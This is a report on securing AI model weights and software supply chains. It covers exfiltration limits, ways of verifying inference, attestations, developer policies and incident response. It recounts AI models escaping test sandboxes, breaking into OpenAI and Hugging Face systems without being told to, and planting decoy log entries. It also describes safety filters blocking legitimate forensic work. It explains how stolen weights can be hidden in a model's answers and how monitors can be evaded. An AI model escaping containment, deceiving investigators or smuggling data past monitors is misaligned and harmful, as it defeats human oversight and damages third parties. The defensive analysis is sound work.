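The same researchers also tested a much stricter limit on the strong model's output. A weaker model outside the limit wrote the answer and asked the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it. On sets of problems that only a stronger model had solved, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the weaker model's mistakes. However, the strong model was given the correct answers in these tests, and on the easier problems the weaker model did nearly as well by answering its own questions.

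Egress limits protect only large files. Some companies run a public model with a private adapter, which may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. The blog post estimates that a thief could copy out an adapter in 20 minutes to eight hours without exceeding the normal traffic of a small team.

### Keeping the exits few

An egress limit has to cover every connection to the outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers each sending one ten-thousandth of the weights, which a limit on each server would not stop. Developers can route all traffic through a few monitored gateways and block everything else. They can also run the language model on separate servers from those that add images, voice and video, as Brown and colleagues suggest, so that the machines holding its weights need to send out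 only text.

This separation slows ordinary work, because engineers also have to move checkpoints, logs and backups. Each exception they obtain gives a thief another way to copy the weights out. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as work it still had to do. The separation also protects video-generating models less, because their own servers have to send out large files.

### Encryption and confidential computing

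Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, because a thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key. It takes little compute compared with running a large model, though the developer has to manage the keys carefully. But the GPU needs decrypted weights, so the server must be able to obtain the key. An intruder on that server may be able to read the weights after decryption, and the attack in the compression study starts from that point.

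Confidential computing extends the protection to weights in use. The hardware keeps a program and its data in a part of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, and produces a signed report of which software is running there. A separate system releases the key only if the report matches an approved version. An attacker who takes over the operating system finds only encrypted data. RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommended this technique.

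To use protected memory, the developer needs hardware that supports it, and engineers find it harder to diagnose faults in memory they cannot inspect. Moving data in and out of the protected memory also takes extra work, which can slow the service. Brown and colleagues note that not every server has hardware protections, and they left these protections out of their estimates.

Confidential computing does not solve the supply chain problem, because if a malicious dependency gets into the approved software, the hardware will correctly report an approved version and release the weights to it. TanStack's infected packages had valid signed statements of origin for much the same reason. People with physical access may also be able to attack the hardware. The protected program still has to send answers to users, so malicious code inside it could hide weights in those answers.

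### Checking the answers

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed using a language model to flag improbable outgoing text, such as long strings of random characters. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful, because even if a gigabyte a day went out unfiltered, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave, though compression would shorten this. But the filter would miss data that a skilled attacker hid in natural-sounding sentences.

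The verification method of Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues checks a model's answers for tokens that an attacker has changed to carry hidden data. A language model chooses each token by a random draw from the likely candidates. The draw depends on a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model and seed can repeat it. The developer records every request, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server repeats the draws for a random sample to look for tokens that depart from the expected result.

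Repeated runs of a model do not match perfectly because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. In the experiments, this left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice of token at those positions.

The researchers tested four open models on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the information sent, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Copying out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one, and its developer might have replaced it by then. If the thief first compressed the weights sevenfold, as described above, 200 days would become about 29.

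Checking answers for hidden data takes less computation than writing them, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The developer also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the developer has to store users' conversations securely, and staff have to investigate false alarms. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference that would greatly affect how many false alarms a busy service has to investigate.

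The method detects hidden data but does not block it unless the developer holds back answers until they pass the check, which would delay them. It also relies on the attacker being unable to alter the records, choose the seeds, predict the sample or take over the checking server. The check may be worthless if the same compromised package runs on both the checking server and the server being checked. The researchers suggest using separate software and a separate team for the checking server, at additional cost.

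### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to make its weights less alike and therefore harder to compress. This made them only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which would add a few hours at most to a two-day theft.

They also examined a proposal to keep changing the weights during a theft, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Part of a language model depends on the product of two tables of numbers. The defender can multiply one table by a matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. They found that a thief can use a standard calculation to convert the pieces to a common form. They recovered a working layer with little effort, but had much more difficulty recovering the whole model at once.

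The researchers considered a hidden watermark the most promising of the three. It records when and where a copy was made, which helps trace a stolen model but does not stop the theft. Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. In the same study, the thief compresses the model severely and then retrains it on up to a billion tokens, but the paper reports no test of the watermark under those conditions. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

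### Chips that leak weights

A compromised chip could send out weights without any malicious software. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, October 2025) demonstrates a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that a chip's designer or manufacturer could make. The Trojan slightly alters the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission to carry one byte of the weights. Someone within radio range can collect the bytes without the intended receiver noticing. A limit on the data in each message would not catch the theft either, because the message itself does not change.

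The Trojan leaked 3,105 bytes a second. The largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to leak with a good signal. With a weak signal, the attacker would have to collect nine copies to correct the errors, which would take about 18 hours. The prototype contained no AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

The attack targets wireless devices such as cameras and phones, but servers in a data centre normally communicate by cable. Even if a server had a wireless transmitter, leaking a terabyte at that speed would take about ten years.

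## Preventive controls and where they have failed

Egress limits help only once an intruder is inside. Other controls aim to keep malicious components out. Each checks a property of a component, such as its version, age or origin, and in 2026 attackers repeatedly used malicious components that passed the check.

### Pinned versions

A project that pins its dependencies lists the exact version of each package, and the installer fetches only those versions. Pinning kept the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 out of LiteLLM's official container image, because they had new version numbers that no existing list contained.

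However, a version label can point to different code over time. Pipelines that had pinned a version tag of Trivy's GitHub add-on still ran the attackers' code. Pinning a digest, a long number calculated from a file's contents, is safer. If anyone changes the file, the digest no longer matches and the installer rejects it. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, recommends digests for the add-ons in build pipelines. TanStack switched to them after its breach.

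Pinning a package to a digest guarantees that engineers get the same file every time, but the file may have been malicious when they chose it. Pinned packages also miss security fixes until someone updates the pins.

### Minimum release age

A minimum release age is an installer setting that blocks very new versions. It relies on other people finding malicious releases quickly, which they often do. The malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, and of Nx Console and Mistral's npm packages in May, all stayed online for less than four hours.

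If every company waited before installing new package versions, there would be fewer early victims to raise the alarm. But security companies also scan new packages automatically. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity on the day of the TanStack attack, reports that the company's automated package analyser detected the malicious versions. An attacker could respond with malware that stays inactive for a week, which scanners would have to detect from its code alone.

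The setting also applies only to the installer where it is configured. Nx Console is an editor extension, so a minimum age for npm packages would not have delayed it. The altered Trivy add-on reached its victims through GitHub's build service, which an npm setting does not control either.

After an attack on Axios, another popular JavaScript package, OpenAI sped up its introduction of a minimum release age and of software that checks where new packages come from. It was still installing both in phases when the worm reached it in May, and it says the two infected computers did not yet have the settings "that would have prevented the download". This is plausible, because the malicious packages were new and the minimum age would have blocked them. The origin check alone would have accepted them, since their statements of origin were valid.

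It is sensible to phase in a new setting that might break engineers' builds, but an intruder needs only one computer that doesn't have it yet, so the order of the rollout matters. The two employees could open repositories containing the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. If a company starts with the staff who can reach such files, a worm that arrives halfway through the rollout is more likely to infect a computer that is less useful to the attacker. Knowing that 95% of computers have a control is little help in judging the remaining risk without also knowing what the other 5% can open.

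### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program and their versions. When a flaw becomes public, the security team can search these lists instead of asking every engineer. An administrator with an SBOM for LiteLLM would have seen that it contained the flawed Starlette framework.

An AI bill of materials also lists models, adapters and datasets, with their sources and versions. If a downloaded model turns out to have a hostile chat template, the developer can use the list to find every product that contains the model. The entry for a dataset shows where the data came from, but not whether anyone tampered with it.

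A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components but does not block an attack. After the March attack, an SBOM could have shown a company which machines had LiteLLM 1.82.7, but by then the malware had probably sent out their credentials. An SBOM can also leave out the component that matters. It usually covers what is inside the finished program, so an ordinary SBOM for LiteLLM would not have included Trivy, a tool that ran during LiteLLM's build.

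### Why valid attestations did not stop Mini Shai-Hulud

A provenance attestation records a package's source repository, the service that built it and the specific build job. When GitHub builds an npm package, the job uses a short-lived token to prove its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service, which then issues a certificate for the signature. Anyone who installs the package can check the signature and compare the recorded details with what they expect.

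Attestations are a good defence against impostors. Someone who uploads a false package under a familiar name, as in the torchtriton attack, cannot produce an attestation that points to the real repository. Attestations could also have exposed the LiteLLM versions that attackers uploaded directly to PyPI with a stolen key in March 2026. A user who required an attestation from LiteLLM's own release system would have rejected them.

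In the TanStack attack, the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and GitHub's build service, because the attackers published from inside that job. A user who checked for the expected builder as well as a valid signature would still have accepted the packages. An attestation identifies the pipeline that built a file, but it cannot show whether anyone tampered with that pipeline.

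TanStack's tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, but the malware had already published the packages while the job was running (Security Boulevard (2026)). Both jobs that released malicious packages ended with the status "failure", which was another sign that something was wrong. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes. The usual attestation-checking tools do not check whether the job succeeded.

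Kurmi and VentureBeat (2026) both described the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, the highest of the standard's three build levels. Level 1 requires an attestation, Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, and Level 3 also requires that service to isolate builds from one another. According to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, so the Level 3 label was wrong even though the signatures were genuine.

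SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the written requirements support its position. On a Level 3 service, one build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses, access the service's signing secrets, or influence the next build. The TanStack attackers did all three. A service that met the requirements would have stopped them when they tried to put false entries into the cache.

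Level 3 would still leave some risks. It does not cover the unsafe job setting that let a stranger's code run in TanStack's pipeline, and it does not show whether the source code is malicious. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared job that someone else maintains, so the project must trust whoever controls that job. LiteLLM's own release system also built and signed the malicious version of October 2026.

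SLSA suggests two further checks. The first is source attestations, which record whether a change went through the required review and make it harder to slip malicious code into a repository. The second is to have independent rebuilders compile the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical file, a poisoned package will differ from the rebuilt copy. Rebuilding suits attacks like the one on TanStack, where the malicious code entered during the build.

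Few organisations can check every attestation for thousands of packages. SLSA therefore lets a trusted verifier check them and publish one signed summary for each package. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake by the verifier would affect everyone who relies on its summaries.

### Signed model files

Publishers can sign models in much the same way. They calculate a digest for every file in the model's folder and sign the list of digests. A user can then tell whether anyone has changed, added or removed a file since the publisher signed the list.

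A signature would have helped against the copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that spread on Hugging Face in May 2026, because the attackers could not sign the files as OpenAI even though they could copy the description. But users would have had to know to expect a signature and check for it, and many were probably following the trending list.

Hostile publishers can also sign their own files. The Mir2k account could have validly signed both its harmless chat templates and the hostile ones that replaced them. A signature also does not cover anything that a script in the folder downloads later.

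Signing also depends on keeping the signing key safe. A worm could steal a key that a developer kept in a code repository, as OpenAI did with its app-signing certificates. Signing does not keep a model secret, since a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one.

### Short-lived credentials and isolated builds

A credential that expires within minutes is of little use to thieves who collect keys now and try them later. LiteLLM's PyPI key was long-lived, so the attackers who stole it could choose when to use it.

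TanStack already used short-lived tokens, and Security Boulevard notes that the attackers stole no npm credentials. They published while a token was still valid. VentureBeat quotes an assessment that TanStack "had the right setup on paper". A shorter token lifetime would not have helped much, because the token has to last long enough for the job to publish a legitimate release, and malicious code in the same job can work just as fast.

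The better protection is to keep untrusted code away from the publishing token. LiteLLM could have run Trivy on a separate machine that had the source code but not the token. The compromised scanner would then have found nothing it could use to publish a release.

Running jobs on separate machines does not fully isolate them if they share files, as TanStack's jobs did through their cache. Giving each kind of job its own cache closes this route but slows builds, because jobs have to download packages that another job has already fetched. TanStack has since removed the unsafe setting and now scans its job definitions automatically.

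### RAND's five security levels

Security standards set out how strong a developer's overall defences should be. RAND's 2024 study of securing model weights defined five levels of security, each by the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
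| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

According to the 2024 study, level 5 was out of reach at the time, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic's current policy refers to level 4 of the scale, and the EU Code of Practice lists the study as an example of relevant guidance.

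The study counts supply chain attacks among the ways to steal weights, so to meet a given security level, a developer must also stop the corresponding class of attackers from getting in through a supplier. The experts RAND consulted in 2026 thought even the weakest class could carry out a software supply chain attack. If they are right, a developer with strong locks and encryption but no control over its software packages could fall short of level 1.

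### What the developers promise

Most large developers have published a safety policy that covers the security of their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found weight security measures in 11 of 12 policies, with Naver's the exception. The policies differ in how clearly they identify the attackers they are meant to stop.

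Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, called ASL-3. Since May 2025, the scope of the ASL-3 security standard has excluded threats from sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

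Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's security level 4 when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to doing this itself if its competitors do not.

For less dangerous models, the recommendations include "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to guard against opportunistic theft. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations at this stage but does not guarantee it. The policy does not specify how the controls work, including whether they set a minimum release age. A central team could avoid OpenAI's problem in May by applying a minimum release age to every computer.

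OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, commits the company to encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping detailed logs, and requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The company screens contractors as well as employees, and outside auditors check its security.

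The framework does not identify the class of attacker these measures should stop, and it has no specific rules for software packages or suppliers. In practice, OpenAI goes further on packages and suppliers than it has publicly promised. It was already introducing a minimum release age and provenance checks when the worm struck.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework has no list of its own rules for bought-in components, so Google DeepMind has to work out what each level requires of its suppliers.

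### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The people who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Under Commitment 6, each company that signs the code agrees to protect its models against theft and unauthorised access or release. The commitment applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

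The company first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the company expects. The code does not require protection against states in every case. The company then adopts the measures in Appendix 4 or alternatives that achieve the same aims, and can phase them in as its models become more capable.

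| Part of Appendix 4 | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Multi-factor login, email filters, rules for removable media, regular software updates |
| 4.2 Unreleased weights | A register of every copy, alerts about copying to unmanaged devices, encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, restricted physical access |
| 4.3 Access to weights | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; security review of software that can reach the weights; limits on output |
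| 4.4 Insiders | Background checks on employees and contractors, staff training, sandboxes for models, checks for tampering in training data |
| 4.5 Assurance | Outside reviews, staged attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, monitoring of all networks and devices, a response team |

Several of these measures apply to suppliers and components. Regular updates would fix known flaws such as those in LiteLLM. Allowing only approved programs to access the weights would block a gateway that an engineer had installed without permission. Background checks cover contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights.

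But the appendix does not mention bills of materials, provenance attestations or a minimum release age. A poisoned update to an approved program could therefore get through, and a company that installed every update immediately to comply with 4.1 would receive it sooner. A check every six months is too infrequent to catch a release that is online for 40 minutes. The security reviews in 4.3 might find the malicious code if the company repeats them for each new version.

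The appendix also concentrates on weights. A company could follow 4.2 and 4.3 closely and still lose its training code from an engineer's laptop, where only the general measures and the monitoring in 4.5 would protect it.

### Whether the promises are enough

The sharpest dispute is over what a developer should do when its security falls behind its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recall that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The version Anthropic (2026) released in February dropped the general form of that commitment. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some cases, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and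 cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He also criticizes the company's new safety roadmap, which sets public goals that Anthropic openly acknowledges are not hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that grading itself in public will put pressure on its own staff.

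Anthropic's roadmap provides some evidence for both sides. The company moved the deadline for a study of highly secure research networks from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Outsiders know about the delay because Anthropic published it, but Anthropic was not obliged to slow model development in the meantime.

That study is also evidence on whether level 4 is attainable. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It had mostly used them to measure lost productivity and had done little work on physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, so isolation looks more practical than it did in May, at least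 for serving a finished model. Research is harder to isolate because engineers constantly bring in new packages and data.

Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 once models can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks its own models could do as early as the start of 2027. Its target date for most of its planned security improvements is 1 July 2027. The company expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by the time such models exist, but by its own dates the models could come first.

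Anthropic also gives two reasons for leaving sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3. The weapons risk behind that standard involves many people using a model without safeguards, and the company thinks a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards is a more likely cause than theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for weapons risk but less convincing for a competitor or a state that wants the model for itself, because one successful theft would be enough.

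Once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the most dangerous category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the framework requires safeguards during development and not only at release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, complained that the company had not specified what those safeguards would be.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began another revision of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time.

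An OpenAI test exposed a weakness in isolating models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The EU code calls for sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, but these work only if the model cannot break out of them. OpenAI now wants governments to set security requirements for developers, companies that host models and companies that build products on them.

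Astra also makes RAND's levels harder to apply. According to OpenAI, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND measured attackers by their staff, time and money. With such a model, a small group could do work that needed a much larger team in 2024, so a defence that met level 3 that year may now stop fewer groups with a million-dollar budget.

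Defenders can use the same models. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its teams and use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

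## Containing a breach and rebuilding systems

When a developer sees signs of a break-in, it has to stop the intruder, find out what they took and repair its systems, often while customers are still using them. The US standards institute NIST published its latest general guidance on this work in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a 2012 handbook, written when companies usually recovered from an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition sets goals for any organisation and leaves out most technical instructions because they change too quickly.

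The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, adapted NIST's approach for AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework tells developers to keep a list of their datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies. It advises them to switch to a safe earlier copy of a model during an attack, then restore or retrain the model from a trusted version and test the result. The framework counts model theft as a type of incident, but none of its six sample playbooks covers stolen weights. The closest covers credentials stolen from cloud servers.

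In January 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems with the agency and its partners. The playbook also explains how the agency protects and uses what it receives. CISA's fact sheet distinguishes routine reports on trends from details of a particular incident. Incident details are especially useful in a supply chain attack, because many companies may have installed the same malicious package. If one victim shares the addresses the malware sends data to, others can search their network records for them.

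Responders work in roughly this order: confirm the signal, preserve the logs, isolate the affected machines and accounts, revoke and replace every credential the intruder could have reached, find out what the intruder read or copied, rebuild from trusted sources, check models and releases for changes, and reopen. Different people can work on several steps at once, but getting the order wrong can undo the work. For example, if engineers rebuild a machine before copying its logs, they destroy evidence of what the intruder did there.

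### Confirming the alarm and saving the logs

Security software produces far more warnings than people can read. Nelson and colleagues advise filtering them automatically, then having someone check whether an incident has happened, how serious it is and how quickly the company must act. They also advise giving outsiders a way to report problems, since a customer or researcher may notice an attack first.

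A false alarm can be expensive for a model developer because the response may stop a training run or cut off customers' access to a model. CoSAI's example plan names the decision-maker in advance. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, a machine-learning engineer does it, and the legal team advises.

The team should then copy the logs to a place the intruder cannot reach, because intruders often delete them. Switching off a machine also erases its working memory, which may contain the malware and the keys it was using. Nelson and colleagues recommend sending logs continuously to a few dedicated servers, so that most of the evidence is already elsewhere when an attack begins.

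To investigate a possible model theft, a developer needs records of who read the checkpoint storage, which jobs ran in the build pipeline and how much data left each network gateway. CoSAI also recommends logging prompts and the actions that AI agents take through their tools. Without these records, investigators might not know whether an engineer or an agent using the engineer's account opened a file.

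### Isolating machines and replacing credentials

The team isolates a machine by cutting its network connections, but leaves it running to preserve the data in its memory. The team also suspends the affected accounts, because an intruder with a stolen password can log in from another computer.

If weights seem to be leaving the network, the team should block the outgoing connection before copying any logs, because an attacker may need only a few hours to copy compressed weights.

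Some organisations delay isolation to watch the intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this is dangerous, because the intruder may reach more systems in the meantime, and they advise consulting lawyers first. Watching makes little sense once an intruder is close to the weights, because the developer cannot take back a copied model even if the evidence helps to identify the thief.

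Engineers who isolate a training cluster can later resume the run from its last checkpoint, so they lose only the work done since then and the use of the processors while the cluster is idle. For a model already in service, CoSAI suggests limiting the number of requests or switching to a safe copy.

The next step is to replace credentials. If an administrator enters a new key on a machine the intruder still controls, the intruder can steal that key too, as the altered RAGFlow program would have allowed.

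The team cannot wait to find out which credentials the intruder used. TeamPCP, for instance, was searching victims' cloud accounts within a day of confirming that a key worked. The team should replace every credential the intruder could have read, because missing a few can let the intruder back in, as happened at Trivy. It also has to revoke the old credentials, because issuing a new key does not always disable the old one. Open login sessions may continue after a password change, so the team has to end those too.

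### Finding the loss and rebuilding

Once the intruder is shut out, the team can investigate more slowly. Nelson and colleagues call estimating the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of responding to it. They recommend searching other likely targets as well as the machines known to be affected, because a superficial search may leave the intruder active elsewhere. If CoSAI's inventory shows where every checkpoint, dataset and set of evaluation answers is stored, the developer can work out which of them each compromised account could open.

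Finding out who was exposed in a breach can take months, especially when an attack affects many organisations. In August 2026, five months after the first malicious LiteLLM releases, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that more than 2,500 organisations might have had credentials exposed. A company that waited for a full count before changing its keys would have left them usable all that time.

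Rebuilding a machine is safer than deleting the malware from it, because the intruder may have left another way in. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, for instance, added their own login key to an account. Engineers should start from backups or original installation files, after checking that these are clean. They also have to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, or the rebuilt machine will be as vulnerable as the old one. Nelson and colleagues say the hardware may need replacing when a very skilled attacker's methods are not fully known.

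Copying a model's files does not change the originals, so theft alone is no reason to retrain. The developer has to retrain only if the intruder may have altered the weights or the training data and no trusted checkpoint from before the break-in exists. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, so a dependable record of past checkpoints is valuable.

The developer can calculate a digest of each checkpoint when it is saved and keep a signed digest on a separate system. After a break-in, a matching digest shows that the file has not changed. A digest cannot reveal poisoned training data if the developer calculated it after training on that data. *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (OASIS Open, 2025) announced CoSAI's response framework together with its paper on signing models. CoSAI also recommends testing restored checkpoints for performance,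 robustness and bias, but such tests can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

Before reopening, the company confirms that the restored systems work and show no signs of the intruder. Nelson and colleagues recommend restoring essential services in a planned order and monitoring them afterwards. A developer might first reopen the service that customers use and leave the release system closed for longer, because a compromised release would spread the attack to everyone who installed it.

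### Three responses in 2026

OpenAI, the model hub Hugging Face and LiteLLM each described their response in public.

| | OpenAI, May | Hugging Face, July | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and limits | Isolated affected machines and accounts, restricted the release of code | Removed the intruder, tightened rules on what its clusters may run | Locked its public registries, removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation |
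| Credentials | Replaced all those in the affected repositories | Replaced the affected ones, then began replacing others as a precaution | Began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor |
| Rebuilding | Signed its apps again with new certificates | Rebuilt the compromised machines | Replaced its image-signing key, later changed its signing method |
| Checks for changes | Reviewed past approvals and published software | Checked its container images and packages | Pointed its container labels back to verified images |

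All three based their response on what the intruder could have reached, not just on what they could prove the intruder had used. They differed most in how quickly they revoked credentials.

### OpenAI's delayed revocation

The computer worm that infected two employees' machines in May reached repositories containing the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. A thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI. The company announced on 13 May that it was replacing the certificates, but it did not plan to fully revoke the old macOS certificate until 12 June.

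macOS makes two checks on a downloaded app. It looks for a valid signature and for notarisation, a separate approval from Apple. OpenAI arranged for new notarisations with the affected material to stop. A thief could still have signed a false app, but macOS would have blocked it unless the user chose to override the warning.

Full revocation would have closed this gap, but macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps signed with the old certificate. The 30-day delay gave people time to install versions signed with the new certificate. OpenAI said it would revoke the old certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

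The delay was reasonable because Apple's approval gave users a second layer of protection. The remaining risk fell mainly on people who installed apps from unofficial sources and ignored the warning. OpenAI told users to avoid installers from emails, advertisements and file-sharing links. OpenAI's explanation covers only macOS, although the thief might also have had the Windows key. The company said Windows users did not have to do anything.

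Most credentials have no second check of this kind, so if a thief has a key to checkpoint storage, the storage service will treat them as an authorised user until someone revokes the key. Revoking it may interrupt training jobs for a few hours, but the thief could steal the model if the key stays active for a month.

OpenAI also reviewed every notarisation made with the old certificates and found no unexpected software. This is fairly strong evidence that the thief did not get a fake app notarised, because Apple issues this approval, and someone who had broken into an employee's computer could not easily have obtained it without leaving a record. The review is weaker evidence about any fake apps that the thief signed but never submitted to Apple.

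### Hugging Face's log analysis

The intruder at Hugging Face used a malicious dataset to run code in the company's processing system, then collected credentials that gave access to other internal systems. OpenAI later identified the intruder as its own models, which had escaped the controls on a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before this was known, states that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack.

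The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security warnings, and several related warnings revealed the break-in. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events, some of which the intruder had created as decoys. Staff first tried to analyse it with leading models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines.

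Hugging Face says the model helped it do in hours what would usually take days. It used the model to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company gives no figures on how often the model was wrong. Investigators can check any theft the model reports against the original log entry, but a theft it missed is harder to find.

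Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs did not have to leave the company's systems. Nelson and colleagues similarly advise restricting access to incident records because they contain sensitive information. Hugging Face now recommends that companies choose and test a model for this work before they need it. A smaller company may not have the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2, but it could rent a machine in advance.

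Hugging Face closed the flaws in the dataset system, rebuilt the compromised machines and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. At the time of the disclosure, it was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

Hugging Face said its container images and published packages were "verified clean", which suggests that it checked them directly. For the public models and datasets on its hub, it said only that it had "found no evidence of tampering". The hub has millions of repositories, most of them made by other people, so Hugging Face cannot rebuild them from its own sources. A developer that depends on one of these models can check it by comparing the file with a digest it saved before July.

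### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

LiteLLM's October compromise began on 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a settings file in a public code repository (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key.

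Removing the file made the key harder to find, but anyone who had already copied it could still use it. An unidentified attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could submit their work. LiteLLM could have given it an account with only that permission, but the platform had a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub treated this token as having already passed the extra login step, so the attacker could change sensitive settings without entering a code. The attacker used the token to run jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories, and these jobs sent out stored secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

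The attacker waited 11 days before publishing anything. To avoid attention, they first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way. LiteLLM allows very few people to approve such changes, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the project.

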